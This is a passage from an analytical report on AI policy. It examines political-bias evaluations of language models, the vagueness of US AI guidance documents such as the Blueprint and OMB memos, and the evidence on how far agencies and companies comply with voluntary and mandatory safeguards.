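| Better for the conservative side | 5 | 0 |

Both models are 90% even-handed, but all ten of Model Y's uneven pairs lean the same way. If the model had no overall lean, each uneven pair would be like a coin toss, and all ten would match only about once in 500 tests (2 × ½¹⁰). A buyer therefore needs to see the direction of the differences as well as the percentage.

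The method also assumes that the two sides deserve equal treatment. That is reasonable for voter identification, where people disagree about what matters most, but not for the claim that vaccines cause autism, which large studies have repeatedly failed to support. A model that argued equally well for and against that claim would pass the paired test but fail at truth-seeking. Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and the government is not a neutral judge. In November 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. Medical associations condemned the change. A supplier whose model follows the research could now contradict its customer, the federal government.

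### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI published its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and refusing to answer without good reason.

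The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and were less objective on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased them more than charged conservative ones. The GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than their predecessors by this measure. OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

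The 30% improvement is the more informative figure, since OpenAI compared the old and new models on the same questions. The 0.01% depends heavily on how often people discuss politics with ChatGPT, because answers on other subjects lower the overall rate. If one answer in a thousand were political, a rate of one biased answer in ten thousand would mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased.

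In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, covering tasks such as essays, stories and analysis. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both requests in a pair got equally helpful answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

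The differences among the top four are too small to matter much, especially since Anthropic warned that the way it set up each model could affect the comparison. Llama's gap is harder to dismiss. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Of its own two models, Opus did so in 46% of answers and Sonnet in 28%. A model can be even-handed by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides. This may be what the users asked for, but someone who reads only one essay will not get a balanced picture.

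Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors' models, which is an obvious weakness. To check the results, it had GPT-5 grade the same answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other in 85%. That makes a bias in favour of Claude less likely, but models that learned from similar text could share the same blind spots. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, so an agency could repeat the test with a different grader.

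For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left on most of the questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

This is consistent with Anthropic's high scores. A model might help both sides equally well when they ask for an essay, yet answer an open question about taxes in terms that most Americans find liberal. But perceived slant measures how far an answer is from what the raters consider the centre, which differs between countries and changes over time. An answer on gun control that seems balanced in Texas might seem extreme in Japan.

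In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible for this sort of reason, and that developers should use approximations such as presenting several reasonable views. Agencies could work with an approximation by choosing the topics that matter for a particular use, publishing the pairs, setting a maximum acceptable gap in each direction, and repeating the test whenever the vendor updates the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced the models they tested in 2025.

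### Testing DeepSeek for Communist Party narratives

The US government has run its own political test on Chinese models. The Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to evaluate them for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alongside four American ones. Most of it covered ability, cost and security, but CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models.

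CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own computers, so the narratives came from the models themselves and not only from filters on DeepSeek's app. A company that builds a product on a downloaded DeepSeek model would get the same narratives.

The result does not show how the narratives got into the models. DeepSeek may have added them in training to satisfy the Chinese rules on core socialist values, or the models may have learned them from Chinese websites that the state had already censored. "Four times as many" could also mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, so buyers need the underlying rates for the topics and languages they will use.

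The comparison also does not show that the American models are neutral. CAISI looked for one foreign party's narratives, and a model could avoid all of them while repeating Washington's. The agency also had a political stake in the outcome. When it released the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that they showed American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

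False claims are easier to test for than political lean. If a model denies that Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, a tester can compare the answer with eyewitness accounts, hospital records and diplomatic cables, without having to find the midpoint between two opinions. Taiwan's legal status is a harder case. Beijing claims the island, most people there reject the claim, and the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position without endorsing it. A tester would be taking a side either by marking every statement of Beijing's view as misleading or by accepting that view as settled fact.

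## Are the documents too vague to follow?

A contracting officer has to judge whether a model slants its answers towards "ideological dogmas", and an engineer has to offer an opt-out "where appropriate". Both have to fill in something the official text leaves out. Critics call such texts vague, but they use the word for three complaints that have different remedies.

One complaint is that some terms have no agreed meaning. The usual example is "fairness", which has several conflicting measures, each with sincere defenders. More detail about testing won't help until somebody chooses a measure.

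Sometimes the meaning is clear but the duty has no threshold. The term "opt-out" is well understood, and the selection-rate ratio has an exact definition, but the employer has no number or list of cases to show where to draw the line.

A document may also fail to name anyone as responsible. Workday and its customers could agree that somebody should answer rejected applicants, but each could expect the other to do it.

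A text can be exact in one of these respects and vague in another. China's testing rules, for example, combine an exact pass mark with the open term "national unity". At a December 2022 Brookings event on the Blueprint, participants discussed whether it defined harms too broadly, which is a question about meaning. Brookings also criticised the lack of a central governing body, which no definition of harm would fix.

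### Why principles work better in medicine

The best-known argument about vagueness compares AI developers with doctors. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles or values for AI. Many of these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. The medical principles are also vague, yet they have shaped how doctors behave. Mittelstadt gives four reasons why AI developers can't expect the same success.

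Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of revising its standards after disasters, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. Institutions such as ethics committees and professional boards decide hard cases, so a doctor seldom reasons directly from "do good" and more often follows a hospital policy or a precedent. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, while a programmer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, can still work as a programmer.

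Without such institutions, developers have to interpret what Mittelstadt calls "essentially contested concepts", such as fairness and dignity, on their own. People can have good reasons for conflicting interpretations, and the conflict may stay hidden until someone builds a system. Mittelstadt also points out that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it. For example, nearly everyone supports equal treatment, but that doesn't justify choosing equal miss rates over equal selection rates. Officials who cite broad support for their principles still have to defend each test separately.

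The comparison with medicine is less damaging for hiring software than for AI in general, because employers already answer to courts under discrimination law, which gives applicants some of the protection that patients have. Mittelstadt still thinks principles have some value. He wants governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and companies to open real projects to study so that precedents can accumulate.

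### Munn's stronger claim

Luke Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that AI ethics principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define their terms to suit a product it has already designed. The oil and gas industry, for example, promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because developers study and work in places that pay little attention to ethics. They are toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them. The outside council that Google set up in 2019 to review its AI work, for instance, had no power to veto a project.

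Munn adds that principles do harm by drawing money and expertise away from better work. That work includes broader efforts, such as involving the communities that AI harms most, and narrower ones, such as auditing systems, documenting data and balancing a set of photographs by gender and skin type.

The narrower proposals weaken Munn's case. A team that balances its photographs has already decided that a system's mistakes should not fall mainly on one group, which is the principle of equal treatment. One of the audit methods he recommends also depends on principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), where the method comes from, concedes that critics find AI principles vague but has internal auditors check systems against the principles a company has declared. Official texts have also taken up some of Munn's remedies. The Blueprint's companion calls for error rates by group, and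 OMB tells agencies to request model cards, which Munn praises. His charge that the principles are toothless holds up better, at least against the Blueprint.

### Two engineers, one sentence

One way to test whether a phrase is too vague is to ask whether two competent, honest engineers could build different systems and both claim to comply with it. The table shows the results of this test for two items from each of three American texts. The example system is the tool that ranks job applicants, except for M-26-04, where it is a chatbot that an agency buys.

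| Text | Phrase or task | One engineer | The other engineer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | An opt-out "where appropriate" | Any applicant can choose a human reader | No opt-out, because recruiters can overrule the tool | A threshold |
| Blueprint | Notice of who designed and who uses the system | Both names on the application page | Both names in an email | Little |
| AI RMF | Evaluate fairness and bias | Equal miss rates | A selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 | A meaning and a threshold |
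| AI RMF | Document the risk that remains | A one-page summary | An entry in a risk register | Little |
| M-26-04 | No slant towards "ideological dogmas" | Presents research on unconscious bias as ordinary social science | Presents it as a disputed political idea | A meaning |
| M-26-04 | A way for users to report violations | An email inbox | A button under each answer | Little |

Both administrations' texts contain phrases too vague to follow. OMB under Trump uses the same kind of qualifier as the science office under Biden, such as "where practicable" and "as appropriate". The clearer item in each text concerns records or communication, like an inbox, which officials can describe exactly without settling any dispute over values. The vague phrase concerns how the system treats people or ideas.

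Differences between designs are sometimes acceptable. A minimum floor area per hen lets farmers choose the shape of the barn, and the hens get their space whatever the shape. A difference matters when it affects the people the value is meant to protect, as it does when an applicant can ask for a human reader under one design but not the other.

The test is also poor at catching a failure to specify who is responsible, because two engineers might agree on a design and both assume that another company will maintain it. OMB encountered this problem with resellers. It acknowledges that when an agency buys an LLM through a reseller, getting information or changes depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". The agency's contract is with the reseller, which may be unable to alter the model.

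A broad value can be applied narrowly in practice. Many programmers now use AI agents to write code and keep standing instructions for them in configuration files. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects and matched their contents to Australia's eight voluntary AI principles. The fairness principle covers both inclusion and unfair discrimination. In the 93 fairness-related files they read closely, the researchers found rules about translating text, supporting screen readers and writing for non-experts, but none about discrimination. Developers on some projects told the agent to disclose its part in the work, while those on others told it to remove every trace.

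These programmers were not trying to follow the Australian principles, and many of their projects probably make no decisions about people. So the study does not show that anyone misread "fairness". But accessibility has a published technical standard and automatic tests, which may be one reason it appears in the files so often.

### Do written principles change what developers decide?

Even a clear document achieves little if developers do not act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM's code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told 90 of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it was based on the ACM code, showed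 them a short version and linked to the full one. All participants then considered 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and reporting problems, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with general encouragement. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one, for example, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at work rather than copy the company's source code onto a personal drive. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On the data collection question, 28% of students who saw the code chose one particular action, compared with 44% of those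 who didn't see it, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

A newer and larger experiment had the same result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to either see a multimedia version of the ACM code or not, and found no measurable difference in their answers. They describe this exposure as passive and suggest testing more active forms. Research outside computing is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of many studies that found an effect only where organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture.

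Neither ACM experiment compared a vague code with a precise one, so neither shows that vagueness was the problem. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that comparison, and it evaluated working software. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them at a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information on a job application. One group received representative training data, and the other three received data from a skewed sample. Of those three, one got no further help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples.

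Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and that group's programs turned out worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

Password storage is a useful comparison because experts largely agree on how to do it well. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment with 20 computer science students, in which 10% of those who received no prompt about security tried to store passwords securely, against 70% of those who were prompted. None of the prompted students' solutions met the academic standards of the time. In their own study, Hallett and colleagues asked 138 developers to write code for storing a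 password. Those who first had to write a specification scored an average of 1.03 out of 7, against 0.47 for the rest, and only two people reached the level of good industry practice.

So a specific request can get developers to try, but they also need skill and suitable tools. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), which reported the students' experiment, noted that even helpful programming frameworks required developers to switch on secure storage themselves. A vendor of hiring software could avoid a similar mistake by running a bias test automatically unless the employer turns it off.

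Written arguments can also change decisions in ways their authors may not want. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. The Blueprint's companion also relies on this comparison.

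Stories may work better than rules. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 19 students recognised one dilemma from the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated emissions tests. None of them said they would write such software, while some of the other students said they would. Students who follow the news may also differ in other ways. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of responsible AI (RAI) work, tested the idea directly by giving some practitioners memorable stories of AI harm. Nine people in the story group connected their own work to wider systems or past incidents, compared with four in the comparison group. The story group also reported more concrete changes afterwards, though only nine people across both groups answered the follow-up survey.

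The experiments suggest that more precise wording alone would change little. Engineers ignored the paper on skewed samples even though its technical advice was clear.

### The case for open terms

Vague words are common in law and often work well there. Federal law requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this causes "undue hardship". In 1977 the Supreme Court took that to mean anything more than a trivial cost. In 2023 it decided that the burden must be substantial in the context of the employer's business. Congress had not changed the phrase, but employers can now read two Supreme Court rulings and many lower-court decisions to see what it requires. If Congress had written a dollar figure into the law, it would have had to keep updating it.

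Broad wording also remains useful when technology changes. The Blueprint's general expectation that an explanation should reflect the real reasons for a decision applies to an LLM as well as to a points system. The companion's more specific call for "fully-transparent models" became awkward to apply within months, once LLMs spread. M-26-04 has a similar problem. The executive order and OMB's requirements focus on LLMs, although the best-known example behind the order was an image generator. Agencies decide whether to apply the requirements to image tools.

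Another reply is that general principles were never meant to work alone. Alex Engler of Brookings told VentureBeat just after the Blueprint's launch that experts in housing, hiring or health care should write and enforce the specific rules for their own fields. The four-fifths rule is a good precedent. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination without mentioning a ratio, and federal agencies added the four-fifths ratio 14 years later. Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, who also praised the Blueprint, told VentureBeat that nobody would know whether its recommendations worked until organisations piloted them and published the lessons.

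### Who fills in the terms?

All these replies assume that someone with authority will eventually define the words. No court applies the Blueprint, and the agencies that might have supplied the details have other priorities. The Education Department has withdrawn the worked examples it gave schools. That mostly leaves companies to decide what is "appropriate", and their promises to governments often have similar gaps. The AI RMF explicitly leaves the task to each organisation by letting it set its own risk tolerance.

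Contracting officers interpret M-26-04, and those at different agencies may disagree. OMB gives them an occasional example, such as that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A supplier that loses a contract can challenge the termination before an appeals board or a federal court, so a judge may one day have to decide what counts as an "ideological dogma". A judge is unlikely to have to interpret "where appropriate" in the Blueprint.

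A company that interprets a voluntary text also pays to comply with any strict reading, while the people who would benefit, such as rejected applicants, usually have no say. The company could at least publish its reading in advance. An employer might state that every applicant can ask for a human reader within ten days, and that it will not use a tool with a selection-rate ratio below 0.8. Applicants could still object that 0.8 is too low, but an auditor could check whether the employer had done what it said.

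## Do government agencies and companies follow voluntary guidance?

An organisation can do what a document recommends for unrelated reasons. A bank that tells people why it refused them credit does what the Blueprint recommends, but federal law required this long before 2022. Researchers can usually find out whether an organisation mentions a voluntary text and whether its public record matches the recommendations, but finding out why it acted, or what it does out of public view, is much harder.

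### Agencies in the Blueprint's first weeks

In November 2022, seven weeks after the Blueprint's launch, Alex Engler reviewed the agencies' progress for Brookings and called it uneven. He saw real work in areas including credit, hiring and health care. For credit and hiring, he cited May 2022 guidance from the consumer finance regulator and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. That guidance came out before the Blueprint, so the Blueprint cannot have caused it. The health department was reviewing racial bias in health care, planned principles for the algorithms involved, and might follow up through Medicare policy.

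Engler found gaps in education, workplace surveillance and law enforcement. The Education Department had announced nothing on the algorithms that help set what many students pay for college. The Blueprint opposes continuous surveillance at work, but the Labor Department's only project on workplace surveillance concerned employers who monitor union organisers. In federal law enforcement, Engler saw almost no regulation of AI "or even introspection". No agency had announced standards for police tools, and nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch. He doubted that federal police would limit their use of facial recognition without orders from above. The Blueprint's disclaimers largely exempted law enforcement, where the government would have had to restrain itself.

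Critics called the Blueprint "toothless". Engler replied that a paper from the White House science office was "never going to have teeth" and that the agencies would do the enforcing. He argued that agencies work harder on problems they have chosen themselves and can hire specialists as they go. But if enforcement depends on each agency's choices, no one else does the enforcing when an agency chooses to do nothing. Engler wanted the White House to press the slower agencies, though the Blueprint had no plan for this.

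His review also shows that agencies sometimes did little even under direct orders. In December 2020 President Trump ordered civilian agencies to list their unclassified uses of AI. The officials who wrote the instructions required only the department, the system's name and a description. Nearly every department gave nothing more, so the public could not tell where a system's data came from, what it predicted, whether people could opt out or whether a contractor had built it.

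At about the same time, OMB told agencies to document how their regulatory powers applied to AI. At least seven departments, including Education, Labor and Justice, did not respond. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported no relevant powers, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. The health department gave a useful answer, describing its authority under 12 statutes.

Engler made some allowance for the Biden administration, which inherited both instructions along with understaffed agencies and a pandemic. Still, the inventory suggests that agencies do about what a binding order specifies and little more. Most departments obeyed the order, but the resulting inventory was nearly useless to anyone worried about privacy or appeals.

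### Five departments out of fifteen

For *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of the 15 federal departments, starting a year after the Blueprint's launch. Five departments had named the Blueprint in a public document: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve, including those five, had done something since October 2022 that matched at least one of its principles. This test was easy to meet, since even a four-hour online meeting about AI in hiring counted.

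Many departments had reasons to act besides the Blueprint. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021, and that September it asked its staff to apply six principles, including fairness and privacy, throughout every AI project. The Treasury appointed a responsible AI official two months after the Blueprint's launch, but did so under a plan for complying with Trump's 2020 order. NIST had started work on the AI RMF in July 2021. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave every department another reason to say something about AI.

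Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments was "limited to non-existent". Their evidence supports "limited" better than "non-existent". Officials need not cite a white paper when they borrow its ideas, as the researchers acknowledge, and might prefer not to cite one that says it is not government policy. The search also did not systematically cover independent agencies such as the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission, which account for some of the progress Engler reported. Interviews with officials might reveal influence that does not appear in the documents.

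The study is also some evidence against the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that agencies were treating the Blueprint as policy. If they had been, more than five departments would probably have mentioned it. But the Chamber's suspicion about purchasing remains untested, because officials seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a product.

Voluntary guidance can spread in ways that are hard to count. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that agencies were drawing on existing AI frameworks to write their own generative AI policies. A department that copies a bias test from a framework into its own manual has followed the framework, even if the manual doesn't cite it.

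### How agencies respond to compulsory safeguards

Unlike the voluntary Blueprint, OMB's April 2025 memo requires agencies to adopt safeguards, much like those in the Blueprint. These apply to *high-impact* uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before release, assess their impact, monitor them for harm, train the staff who use them and offer an appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

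Reporters contacted 28 agencies that month for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | It had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Details of safeguards for 90 high-impact uses | It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
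| NASA | Proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | Monitoring was unfinished, and nobody independent had reviewed the system |
| State | Some safeguards for two high-impact uses | Neither entry described an appeal process |
| EPA | One high-impact use in operation | It had not met all the requirements, and it had reclassified another system |
| Energy | No high-impact uses in operation | It had reclassified the two it had listed before |
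| Homeland Security | No updated inventory | It published one in July |

The deadline evidently had some effect, since the Labor Department says it stopped using systems that fell short, which the Blueprint did not require any agency to do. Agencies also had time to prepare, because the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024. But the results are about as uneven as those Engler described in 2022, even though the safeguards are now mandatory.

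Agencies must meet OMB's requirements for high-impact AI only for the uses they classify as high-impact. In the government's combined inventory for 2025, 445 uses were labeled high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Agencies decided that a further 110 were not high-impact even though OMB's rules presumed that they were. Some of those decisions are surely right, such as the Energy Department's reclassification of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that mostly helps staff write and search. But because reclassifying a use frees an agency from the requirements, agencies have a motive to do it too readily. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that the discretion OMB's memo gives agencies makes consistent practice harder.

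Homeland Security's late inventory shows both good and bad practice. The department said a visa database that uses facial recognition was not high-impact because officers use it only to search for information, which at least gives others a reason they can dispute. Its border agency gave no reason for downgrading an identity app for travellers, and deleted the description of safeguards it had already entered. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, where most of the requirements do not apply, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports these changes.

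The department also declared an appeal process "not applicable" to a new airport screening tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a mistake could keep someone from travelling or lead to their detention. ICE has already retired a tool it introduced in January to screen job applicants' résumés. It may have done so because of the safeguards, or because the tool didn't work.

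### What auditors found inside agencies

Agencies choose what to enter in their inventories. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, can also interview staff and ask for records.

The IRS's inspector general examined five AI uses and found testing documents for only one (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). Staff said they had checked the data in every case but had not prioritized documenting the checks. Even if they did check, nobody can now repeat the checks or learn whether they covered bias. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, for the high-impact systems it was using.

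An earlier GAO audit found that the tax service's inventory left out several AI tools that officials said they had acquired under contract to help build criminal cases. Using AI for this purpose can have serious consequences for the people affected.

The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses in April 2026. In September, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and a board to govern AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, but GAO found that the agency began to comply with the law on AI inventories only in spring 2026, FedScoop reported.

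GAO had already found widespread lapses in December 2023, when it judged five agencies' inventories complete and 15 incomplete or inaccurate. The number of uses to document has grown quickly since then. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2026) put the latest one-year increase in reported uses at nearly 70%. CDT's announcement described the first year under OMB's memo as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

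Some agencies may be unable rather than unwilling to comply. FedScoop noted that in their 2025 plans for carrying out the memo, agencies named much the same obstacles as the year before, including poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of people with AI skills.

The Defense Department has struggled even with principles it wrote itself. It adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020 and in 2022 set out 64 lines of work for putting them into practice. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still had to recommend that the responsible office address its staffing needs and define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials resolve problems with responsible AI. The department had already changed what the term covers that January. Under its new strategy, responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.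 An auditor checking whether the department follows its approach to responsible AI will therefore look for something different than in 2022.

Australia has had a similar problem. Its agencies publish statements about how they use AI. A report described by Region (2026), an Australian news site, recommended rewriting the standard for these statements so that agencies could no longer comply "formally" while saying nothing meaningful.

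### What companies tell their customers

Companies have no inventory to complete, so researchers study what they publish. *Aligned with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?* (Obar, D'Agostino and Akinyemi, 2025) examines whether 40 companies' privacy and AI notices give the kind of information the Blueprint calls for under "notice and explanation". The researchers used ten criteria, such as plain language, an account of how the AI works, and a description of its risks, each worth a full star, half a star or nothing. The average score was 2.95 out of 10.

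All 40 companies linked to their notices from the home page and named the laws that applied. If those two criteria earned full stars, the average company got less than one star from the other eight combined. Many companies described how they stored or processed data, but only 18 said how long they kept it. Few explained how their AI systems worked or what could go wrong. Most put information about AI somewhere other than the privacy policy, and 34 of the notices required at least a US twelfth-grade reading level.

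The pattern makes sense if lawyers write the notices mainly to satisfy existing law. Privacy statutes often require a company to say what data it collects, and the companies did much better on these disclosures than on those about AI. A rejected job applicant would learn from a typical notice that the employer stores personal data, but not that software ranked the application or what the ranking meant.

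Obar and colleagues checked whether the companies had made the information public, and mostly they had not. The low average does not show that the companies rejected the Blueprint, because they never promised to follow it and some may not have read it. The Blueprint also asks for notice of a particular system and an explanation with each decision, so a lender could give excellent reasons in its refusal letters and still score badly for the general notice on its website.

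### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Fifteen companies had signed the 2023 White House voluntary commitments before Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

To score the companies, the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording and wrote criteria for each. A company earned a point on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024, and zero otherwise. OpenAI's 83% therefore means 25 points out of 30, and Apple's 13%, the lowest score, means four.

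Only a few of the indicators concern democratic values directly. The table sets three of them beside one on capabilities.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Takes steps to advance privacy | At least 10 of 16 |
| Reports on risks to society, such as effects on fairness and bias | 7 of 16 |
| Deliberately attacks its model to look for all the listed risks, including bias and discrimination | 2 of 16 |

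Every company described what its model could do, but fewer than half reported on bias. Market incentives may explain much of the difference, since describing a model's capabilities also helps to sell it. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the reports on capabilities.

To earn the point in the last row, a company had to show that its tests covered every risk on the White House's list, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did. A company that tested thoroughly for discrimination but never checked for self-copying would get zero, so the other 14 companies may still have tested for bias.

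The privacy point was easier to earn. The companies had promised only to work on "advancing privacy", and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Apple, which ranked last overall with four points, earned the privacy point, while Anthropic, which ranked second, did not. The companies might have ranked quite differently under a strict test, such as whether a company deletes users' conversations on a fixed timetable.

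Vague promises also made the scoring less reliable. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. They attributed many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording and settled them by discussion. If two careful readers differ on a quarter of the scores, a company's lawyers can easily find a reading that the company already satisfies. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers thought the promise required sharing something beyond what was already public.

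The overall average is probably too high because four of the 30 indicators concern ways to mark or detect AI-generated sound and images. Companies that make no such models got those points automatically, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. But the average may also understate what companies do in private. They scored worst, averaging 17%, on protecting *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Secrecy is harder to justify for bias tests, since publishing an error rate for each demographic group does not help anybody steal the model.

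The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the first group's higher scores partly reflect existing good practice rather than the effect of signing. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical advice on such commitments.

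### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate's words or actions, or mislead people about when, where and how to vote. The companies made eight commitments, including looking for such material on their platforms and being open with the public about their policies.

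A year after the pledge, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the companies had reported and published the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies had three chances to report. A senator wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates that September, and the Brennan Center asked them directly in December. About 85% answered the senator, but fewer than half used either of the other two chances. On average, a response addressed 66% of the eight commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times.

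The companies had made the same promises in each case, and the difference was who asked. The senator may have succeeded because Congress can call hearings and write laws.

The answers also varied in quality. X, the social network, told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no measures. Google described a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. It later told the Brennan Center that it had restricted the election questions its chatbot Gemini would answer, a claim that outsiders could test in a few minutes. Amazon's reply, sent by Schrantz (2025), listed fairness among eight dimensions of responsible AI and mentioned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It discussed watermarks for AI-generated images, which are relevant to the accord, but did not mention elections.

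The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met or not reported, and excused companies from those that did not fit their business, such as content policies for the chip designer Arm. The reviewers assumed the companies' statements were true and did not check them against outside information, so a rating of "met" rests on the company's own account. Because the accord provided no common measures or audit, the Brennan Center often had no way to verify even a detailed answer.

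### Disclosure is not conduct

A score based on publications can be too low or too high. The tax service's staff said they had checked their data but had kept almost no records, so a study of documents would have given them less credit for work they may have done. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They gave credit for any step in the right direction, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere.

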